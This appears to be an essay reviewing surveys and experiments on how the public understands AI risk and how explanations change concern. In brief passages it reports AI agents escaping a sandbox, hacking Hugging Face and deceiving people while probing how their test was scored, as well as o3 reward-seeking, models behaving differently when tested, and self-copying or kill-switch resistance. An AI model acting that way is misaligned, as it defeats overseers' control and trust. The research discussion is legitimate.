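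Some sceptics thought AI was harmless because it has no consciousness or emotions. They and people who fear the conscious, hostile machines of films both seem to assume that a machine would need feelings to turn against people, and they disagree only about whether it will have them. A poll with fixed answers would put the two groups at opposite ends of the scale, although they could be making the same mistake about what would cause the harm.

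Many of those who answered "not yet" treated AI's current limits as reason enough not to worry. Rethink Priorities points out that this conclusion needs further premises, such as that AI will not soon become capable and that people could respond quickly if it did. Some respondents in the climate surveys made the same assumption about global warming. The comments on AI are three years old, and one person who felt safe because Siri could not reliably take dictation might answer differently now.

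Few respondents raised the smaller themes. Two respondents, or 0.6%, said that AI could do no harm because it is not physical, so roughly 330 people must have disagreed with the statement. The 5% who thought AI was not sentient or capable enough were therefore about 17 people.

Rethink Priorities did not formally analyse the comments of people who agreed with the statement, although these could have shown how they thought AI might cause harm. The researchers had the impression that these comments were less informative, because many people just repeated that AI was a risk. A formal count of how many gave any cause would have been useful, since agreement with the statement is often cited as evidence that the public takes the danger seriously.

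### What people know about how AI works

Some surveys test what people know about how companies build AI. They show how common false beliefs are, such as the belief that AI can do only what people program it to do. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults and published the full data. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) analyses that data.

| Question | Correct answer | Most common wrong answer |
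|---|---|---|
| What do chatbots do? | Write and answer questions with text (86%) | Play video games, or control robots (5% each) |
| How does AI learn to write? | It read huge amounts of text (39%) | Programmers wrote down rules (33%) |
| What does it do when it answers? | Guesses which words should come next (28%) | Looks up the exact answer in a database (45%) |
| What does "hallucination" mean? | The AI makes things up (51%) | The AI creates images in its mind (21%) |

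The belief that programmers wrote an AI system's rules matters most for the pathway to loss of control. If the system followed written rules, harmful behaviour would come from a careless or malicious programmer, and somebody could find the faulty rule and correct it. One of Rethink Priorities' respondents thought AI "should be easy to program to act in responsible ways", which would be a sensible remedy if programmers did write the rules but, like banning spray cans to stop global warming, is based on a mistaken idea of the cause.

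The correct answers to these questions are not enough to explain the pathway either. Someone who knows that a chatbot guesses the next word might conclude that it could never pursue a goal, because that answer leaves out the later training on scores, which produced the reward-seeking in the o3 experiments. The database answer is also more reasonable than it seems, because many chatbots can search the web before they reply.

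Using AI does not seem to teach people much about what happens when it answers. Among regular users, 27% chose the correct answer, compared with 28% of all respondents. Users were also no more likely than non-users to know what a hallucination is (49% against 52%). Frequent users and college graduates, however, did better on how AI learns to write.

Some of these questions test vocabulary as much as knowledge. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025, and 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. A few months later, half of Searchlight's respondents failed to define "hallucination". Some people evidently know that chatbots get things wrong but don't know the word for it, much as many machine-learning researchers did not recognise the name of a method they use. YouGov (2026) found that only 34% of Americans,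 and 41% of daily users, could say that "LLM" stands for "large language model", but knowing this would not help anyone explain how such a model could cause harm.

Americans have heard much more about AI in recent years, but there is little sign that they know more about how it works. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 48% had heard or read a lot about AI in February 2026, up from 26% in 2022. In a 2023 Pew quiz, 32% knew how large language models produce answers, according to IT-Online. The figure in Searchlight's survey was 28%, although its question was worded differently.

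People's first associations with AI are mostly mundane. When Pew asked people in 2026 what technology came to mind first when they thought of AI, 29% said chatbots and only 8% mentioned robots or science fiction. *From tools to thieves* (2025) collected the metaphors that Americans use for AI. The most common were a tool (10%), a brain (10%), a search engine (9%) and a robot (8%). The search engine metaphor fits the belief that chatbots look up their answers. Neither survey asked about harm, so films may still influence how people imagine a catastrophe.

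Knowing where organisations use AI can be as important as understanding how it causes harm. Communications of the ACM's *What Do You Think About AI?* describes a survey of 3,513 British adults published in March 2025. Of the respondents, 61% had heard of large language models, but only 18% knew that organisations may use AI to decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. Someone who does not know about that use is unlikely to think of the harm a biased system could do there, even if they understand how biased data makes a system unfair.

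*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) is the survey that comes closest to testing whether people understand what causes harm. The researchers gave 960 Americans short stories, based on real incidents, about an invented chatbot called Waso. In one, a user asks about property lines and Waso cites a law that doesn't exist. In another, a user asks for fun places to visit nearby, and Waso gives an address along with a real person's name, email address and phone number. The researchers wanted to know which kinds of failure people were aware of and which risks they connected with those failures.

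Participants were widely aware of failures they could see in the chatbot's answers, such as made-up facts, but often unaware of failures that begin earlier, when developers design a system, collect data for it or decide to release it. As a result, they are less likely to think of remedies that only developers can apply, such as keeping private phone numbers out of the training data, than of those users can apply themselves, such as checking whether a law exists.

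Li and colleagues also asked eight experts which failure each of the 24 stories illustrated. After seeing the answers, the researchers moved two stories to a different category and accepted more than one possible failure for another four. Experts can evidently disagree about the causes of even everyday harms. They would disagree more in a similar survey about loss of control, which would also have few real incidents to draw on.

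### Comparing the public with experts

Two large studies asked experts and the public the same questions. For *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2025), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of them also in Germany. They wrote 71 one-line scenarios, such as "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat". Each person rated 15 of them for likelihood within ten years, risk, benefit and overall value (how positive or negative the development would be). The table shows the average ratings on a scale from −100 to +100.

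| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 25.2 | 12.7 |
| Risk | 19.3 | 34.7 |
| Benefit | 15.3 | −5.2 |
| Overall value | −4.0 | −19.7 |

The experts saw less risk and more benefit than the public, although their overall judgement was still slightly negative. The public thought it more likely than the experts did that AI would destroy humanity or escape human control, but the experts thought it more likely that AI would favour certain groups of people.

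Brauner and colleagues then estimated how much weight each group gave to risk and benefit. On the scale in the table, their results amount to two formulas:

- Experts: value = −10.1 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit
- Public: value = −3.6 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

Experts who rated the risks 10 points higher gave an overall value about 2 points lower, compared with 3.6 points lower among the public. Benefits counted about three times as much as risks for experts and about twice as much for the public. Brauner and colleagues conclude that experts discount risk more heavily, possibly because they are more familiar with AI.

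However, the public was more negative overall almost entirely because the two groups differed in how risky and how useful they thought the scenarios were, not because they weighted risk and benefit differently. Putting the public's average ratings of risk and benefit into the experts' formula gives −20.1, almost exactly the −19.7 the public actually gave. The experts' lower weight on risk makes little difference on average because their formula also starts from a lower base.

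The survey cannot show where those ratings came from, because the researchers did not ask participants for their reasons. The typical participant finished in under ten minutes, which leaves less than eight seconds for each of the 75 ratings, too little time to work through a chain of cause and effect. Brauner and colleagues accept that they measured quick emotional reactions more than considered judgements.

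Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, published in April 2025, compares 2024 surveys of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts. About half of the public (51%) were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 15% of the experts. The public was also much more likely to be highly worried about job losses (56% compared with 25%), but similar shares of both groups were highly worried about inaccurate information (66% of the public and 70% of the experts) and bias (55% of each). Most of both groups (58% of the public and 56% of the experts) feared that the government would regulate AI too little.

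### What a gap in ratings can mean

Some of the gap between experts and the public may come from different values or interests. In Pew Research Center's surveys, 76% of the experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public. An AI researcher and a call-centre worker could agree on how many call-centre jobs AI will replace, and how, but only the worker stands to lose one.

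Knowledge could also explain part of the gap between experts and the public. Experts may know of technical limits that make some dangers less likely, or they may be too far from ordinary workplaces to see what is happening there. If technical knowledge makes people calmer, better-informed members of the public should worry less, but the evidence is mixed. Brauner and colleagues cite studies in which people who were more familiar with AI trusted it more, while Li and colleagues cite one in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risks. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 63% of people who often used AI tools were concerned that AI would end the human race, against 37% of those who never used them. Age could account for some of that difference, because younger people were also much more concerned.

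The size of the gap also depends on who counts as an expert. Giancarlo Pasquini, who worked on Pew's report, told Communications of the ACM that there is "no definitive source of who is an AI expert". Pew chose people who had written papers for or presented at AI-related conferences, and included those who work on business and ethics as well as technology. Brauner and colleagues invited researchers they knew and people who had recently published, and asked them to forward the invitation. Eleven of their 119 experts said they had only basic knowledge of AI.

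The experts Pew surveyed also differed by gender and employer. Of the men, 53% were more excited than concerned about AI, compared with 30% of the women. Among those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Results from a sample with more women or academics would have been closer to the public's on these questions.

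Neither study set out to recruit specialists in AI risk, whose answers might have widened, closed or reversed the gap. In LEAP, for example, the experts gave a higher probability to a disaster caused by AI than the public did. Experts can be more or less worried than the public, depending on which experts and which danger a survey covers.

Researchers could separate knowledge from the other possible reasons by asking both groups to explain how a particular harm would happen and having scorers grade the answers without knowing who wrote them. If experts and lay people with equally good answers still gave different ratings, knowledge of how the harm would happen could not explain the difference.

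## Experiments that explain AI risk and measure the effect

If lay people and experts differ partly in what they know, explaining how AI could cause harm ought to narrow the gap. Researchers have tried headlines, articles, videos, a public talk and days of group discussion. They mostly measured how concerned people became, what they would prioritize and which policies they supported. Nobody seems to have asked people afterward to describe how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and scored their answers. There is decent evidence that explanations can make people more concerned, but almost none on whether they improve understanding.

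### Headlines, articles and videos

Some critics say that talk of extinction distracts people from harm that AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tests this claim with three online experiments, run in 2024 with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. The researchers randomly assigned people to read nothing or to read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI threatening humanity, its present harms such as bias, or its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten all the headlines and opening lines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ only in content.

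In the first experiment, people who read the extinction headlines rated AI's ability to cause a catastrophe 0.28 points higher, on a scale from 1 to 5, than people who read nothing. The difference in the third experiment was 0.25 points, and both differences are about a fifteenth of the scale's range. The headlines had no consistent effect on concern about present harms. In the second experiment, readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which would support the critics, but the larger third experiment showed no such effect. People in the third experiment thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, whatever they had read.

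Showing people five headlines can't reveal how years of coverage affect their attention, and headlines are too short to explain how AI could cause harm. Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes across the three experiments, including whether people signed a petition, but they did not measure comprehension.

Earlier studies used longer material and weaker designs. *The effectiveness of AI existential risk communication* (Georgiadis, 2023), a study for the Existential Risk Observatory, asked 500 American and Dutch adults the same questions before and after they saw a news article or video. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Participants also listed likely causes of extinction. Depending on the article or video, 26% to 64% ranked AI higher afterward or added it to their list.

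There was no comparison group, so some of the change may have come from people guessing what the researchers hoped to see. Georgiadis also counted a move towards AI as an effect and a move away from it as no effect, although some people change their answer when asked the same question twice. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, a survey of about 570 Americans, shows how much this way of counting can mislead. In its main round, each participant read one short argument about AI risk. Afterwards 20% raised their estimate of the danger and 15% lowered it, and the average rose by only 1.3 percentage points. Counting only the 20% would have made the arguments look far more effective than they were.

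In a pilot study by Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, participants spent an average of three minutes on educational material about catastrophic risks, and 79% then said they had become more concerned. The study has a related weakness, because asking people whether they have changed their minds makes it easy for them to say yes.

For *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, Johanna, an Oxford master's student, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or, as a comparison group, no article. Each article described misuse and misalignment as routes to catastrophe, but one was frightening, one was hopeful about solutions and one moved from fear to hope. The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. Of its readers, 9% gave the risk the highest rating on a seven-point scale, compared with 2% of people who read no article. All three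 articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, and the differences between their effects were small enough to be due to chance.

Johanna describes the work as highly imperfect and says it tested too many things without firm hypotheses. The questions covered readers' emotions, the level of risk, regulation, a six-month pause in AI development and whether readers intended to read more. They didn't cover what readers had learned, which was a missed opportunity because the articles included some information about causes.

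### A public talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments collected from colleagues, and the audience also asked questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed a survey both before and after the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) analyses their answers.

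People who choose to attend a talk about a book with that title are not typical. Before the talk, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or severe loss of power was already in the 40–60% band, while the median AI researcher had said 5% in 2023. People answering the Harvard question were also told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised their estimates.

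After the event the median was in the 60–80% band. That looks like a jump of 20 points, but it is mostly a result of the wide bands. When Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each band, the average rose by about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people stayed in the same band. The changes depended on how much people said they had already heard about the subject:

| Earlier familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
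|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The simplest explanation is that newcomers were hearing the arguments for the first time, while the others had already taken them into account. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have responded more to the counterarguments, such as the argument that language models learn from human writing and so may be better able to interpret human goals. However, the fall among experts comes from just two people. There was no comparison group, one of the researchers was the speaker, and people rated their earlier familiarity only after the event, when the discussion might have changed how much they thought they had known.

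The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. People also became more confident in their estimates, newcomers most of all. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign of greater clarity. The added confidence could equally reflect the illusion of explanatory depth, since an hour with a fluent speaker can make an argument feel familiar. They could have checked by asking people to write out how AI would disempower humanity and then rate their confidence again.

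### Which harms people say would move them to act

Some researchers have compared messages about different harms to help campaigners decide which dangers to talk about. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The aim was to find messages that would lead people to sign a petition or contact a representative. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction had a modest score, inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last.

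According to the paper's summary, existential risk did worst in all demographic groups, but the detailed results put it fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24. The method also forces people to choose between messages, so it can't show how much any message would change their views compared with reading nothing. A theme that came last could still increase concern, as the extinction headlines did in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments.

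The result for weapons suggests that people are not put off by the size of a catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute that theme's score partly to current worries about global security. Another possible reason is that people already know what a weapon does and who might use one, so they can work out for themselves how the harm would happen.

In a British trial from March 2026, the Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, had 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. Extinction was again the weakest subject, scoring 14 out of 100, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay for people who work on AI safety. The trial was randomised and preregistered, so it is better evidence than a choice between slogans, though it is much easier to say one would act than to do so.

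Hearing about a real incident may make AI catastrophe more believable. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal Americans. In July, the script cited warnings of catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, the script instead described how OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, many were horrified, and talk of catastrophic risk no longer struck them as fearmongering.

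Engagious calls the effect sizable but gives no figures. The August script also differed in other ways, for example by including an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction, so the story of the break-in may not account for the whole effect.

### Panels that question specialists

Unlike readers of an article, people in a deliberative poll can ask questions, such as how a program would get hold of a weapon. *DeliberationBench* (2026) explains the method, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. The organisers poll a random sample of citizens, give them balanced reading material, have them talk in small groups and question experts who disagree with each other, and then poll them again.

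*Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024) reports such a poll, with a control group, on three government uses of AI: deciding where refugees should live, helping people on welfare into work, and parole. Participants became more supportive of using AI after learning more about these uses. Explanation seems to have reassured people about this kind of AI, but it might not reassure them about loss of control, where they might hear of dangers they had never considered.

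Other panels have also dealt mainly with more immediate questions. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll of 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. The participants discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that help decide who gets a job, medical care or housing. Participants in a separate forum on AI agents were wary of medical and financial uses, but the lab reports that they were open to these if the agent needed a person's approval before completing an action. This answer is promising because it connects a safeguard to a particular step.

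In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland met for four days, the first of which they spent learning about AI. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) presents their 20 proposals and a survey of the 734 people from whom the organisers chose the participants. In the survey, 63% were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, and about 40% put preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI among their top two priorities for Swiss policy. The assembly grouped its proposals under five headings: the role of the state, education, work, labelling of content, and responsible practices. It had no heading for keeping control of very capable systems, although participants did call for limits on how far AI systems may make decisions on their own.

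The members may have discussed loss of control and decided that other problems were more urgent, or they may never have learned enough about it to propose anything specific. The proposals don't show which happened, but a short written test on the first and last days would have helped to find out.

Panel members' understanding of AI risk would matter more if such panels gained real power. Landemore (2026) argues in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* that a citizens' assembly independent of AI companies and national governments could slow the development of dangerous AI, but that slogans won't. The assembly's members would have to decide which systems are too dangerous to build yet, which is hard to do without knowing how those systems might cause harm.

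### What the studies did not test

The table sorts the experiments and message tests by what they measured. Estimates of probability are under concern.

| Study | Compared with | Concern or estimated risk | Priority or willingness to act | Policy support | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | No headlines | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Georgiadis | Same people before | Yes | No | Yes | Open answers, but no score |
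| AI Impacts | An argument about music | Yes | No | No | Self-rating only |
| Johanna | No article | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kestin and Soares | Same people before | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Other messages | No | Yes | No | No |
| Engagious | An earlier script | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Field's experiment, which randomly assigned readings to AI experts, also measured only opinions. Arnesen and colleagues report a gain in knowledge, but about topics such as how a government would use AI in parole decisions.

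AI Impacts came closest to testing comprehension of AI risk by asking "Do you understand this argument?" Participants may have overestimated their understanding, a bias known as the illusion of explanatory depth. The survey introduced every argument as a reason why advanced AI might threaten humanity, including a sham argument that said only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Participants rated the sham argument the third most compelling of the 11, although it did little to raise their estimates of the danger. So people may call an argument compelling even when it doesn't describe any way AI could cause harm. AI Impacts has published all the participants' written comments, which researchers could still score for whether they describe the causal steps that lead to harm.

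### How a message can persuade without explaining

A message can persuade people through trust instead of explanation, as the July script from Engagious did with liberals. Someone convinced this way has learned who is worried but not what would go wrong. Fear can also persuade people without adding to their understanding. Johanna found that fearful emotions were the main reason the frightening article raised perceived risk more than the hopeful one, even though both described the same two routes to catastrophe.

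A true story can also leave out the cause. The August script described how AI agents had escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, hacked another company and deceived people. It didn't explain why, and participants began to bring up *The Terminator*, *I, Robot* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, probably encouraged by the script's reference to Hollywood. METR's investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how their test was scored. Participants who pictured Skynet would have become more worried about AI but misunderstood the agents' motive.

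Learning more can lower a person's concern. In the first round of the AI Impacts survey, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them, and 12 made no change. In later rounds AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, and the estimates rose on average. Suppose a reader learns both why power would be useful to an AI system and why that doesn't prove the system would seek it. The reader understands the pathway better and may well think it less likely, so the lesson would appear to have failed in an experiment that measured only concern.

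### The dispute over which harms to stress

Trippenbach and colleagues make the fullest case for talking about familiar harms. They argue that people avoid thinking about their deaths, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their lives. They therefore recommend that campaigners start with jobs, children and relationships. If the public is angry about a teenager's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot, it could demand safety tests, outside audits and legal liability. Those measures would also offer some protection against catastrophe.

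The editors of *Nature* reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. In a 2023 editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, they called talk of existential risk fearmongering and asked for serious discussion of "actual risks" instead. Trippenbach and colleagues take the catastrophic risks seriously, but think focusing on familiar harms is the better way to get protection from catastrophic ones.

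They acknowledge that nobody has tested whether the three psychological barriers operate for AI in particular, and that a campaign about children could lead only to age limits on chatbots. Another problem is that people in their focus groups cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw the threat as a political matter, because they thought retraining was their own responsibility.

The opposing argument is that people who hear only about familiar harms can't judge remedies for unfamiliar ones. An age limit may protect a child, but it does nothing about a system that copies itself to other computers. An audit could cover both kinds of harm, but if voters think it is for catching bad advice to teenagers, a company can satisfy them with one that never checks whether the model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. There is also an argument from honesty. When a reader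 of Georgiadis' results objected that success shouldn't mean giving more people a new nightmare, the Existential Risk Observatory's representative replied that people have a right to know, just as they did about climate change.

Most of the evidence concerns the claim that familiar harms move people more than unfamiliar ones, which the American message test and the British trial both support. Engagious reports that participants in its first round backed six proposed policies, including government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaigner who wants only those six policies may not need to explain loss of control. But support for all six doesn't show that people could choose between them, or would notice that a kill switch might not work on a system able to resist it.

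Other results weaken the case for avoiding the subject of catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that warnings about extinction reduce concern about present harms, so campaigners don't have to choose between them for that reason. Johanna's frightening article made people more inclined to read and talk about AI risk, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people shut out any mention of death, though they found it less credible than the hopeful article. The August script from Engagious began with jobs, data centres and children, moved on to the Hugging Face break-in and only then raised catastrophe.

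No experiment has tested the claim about judging remedies. Researchers could randomly assign people to read about chatbots and children, about how training can give a system an unintended goal, or about something unrelated to AI. Everyone would then see the same three proposals, such as an age limit, an outside audit and a restriction on what AI systems may access, and say which harms each would prevent and why. If people who had read only about children explained the access restriction as well as those who had read about training, there would be much less reason to worry about leaving the public unprepared.
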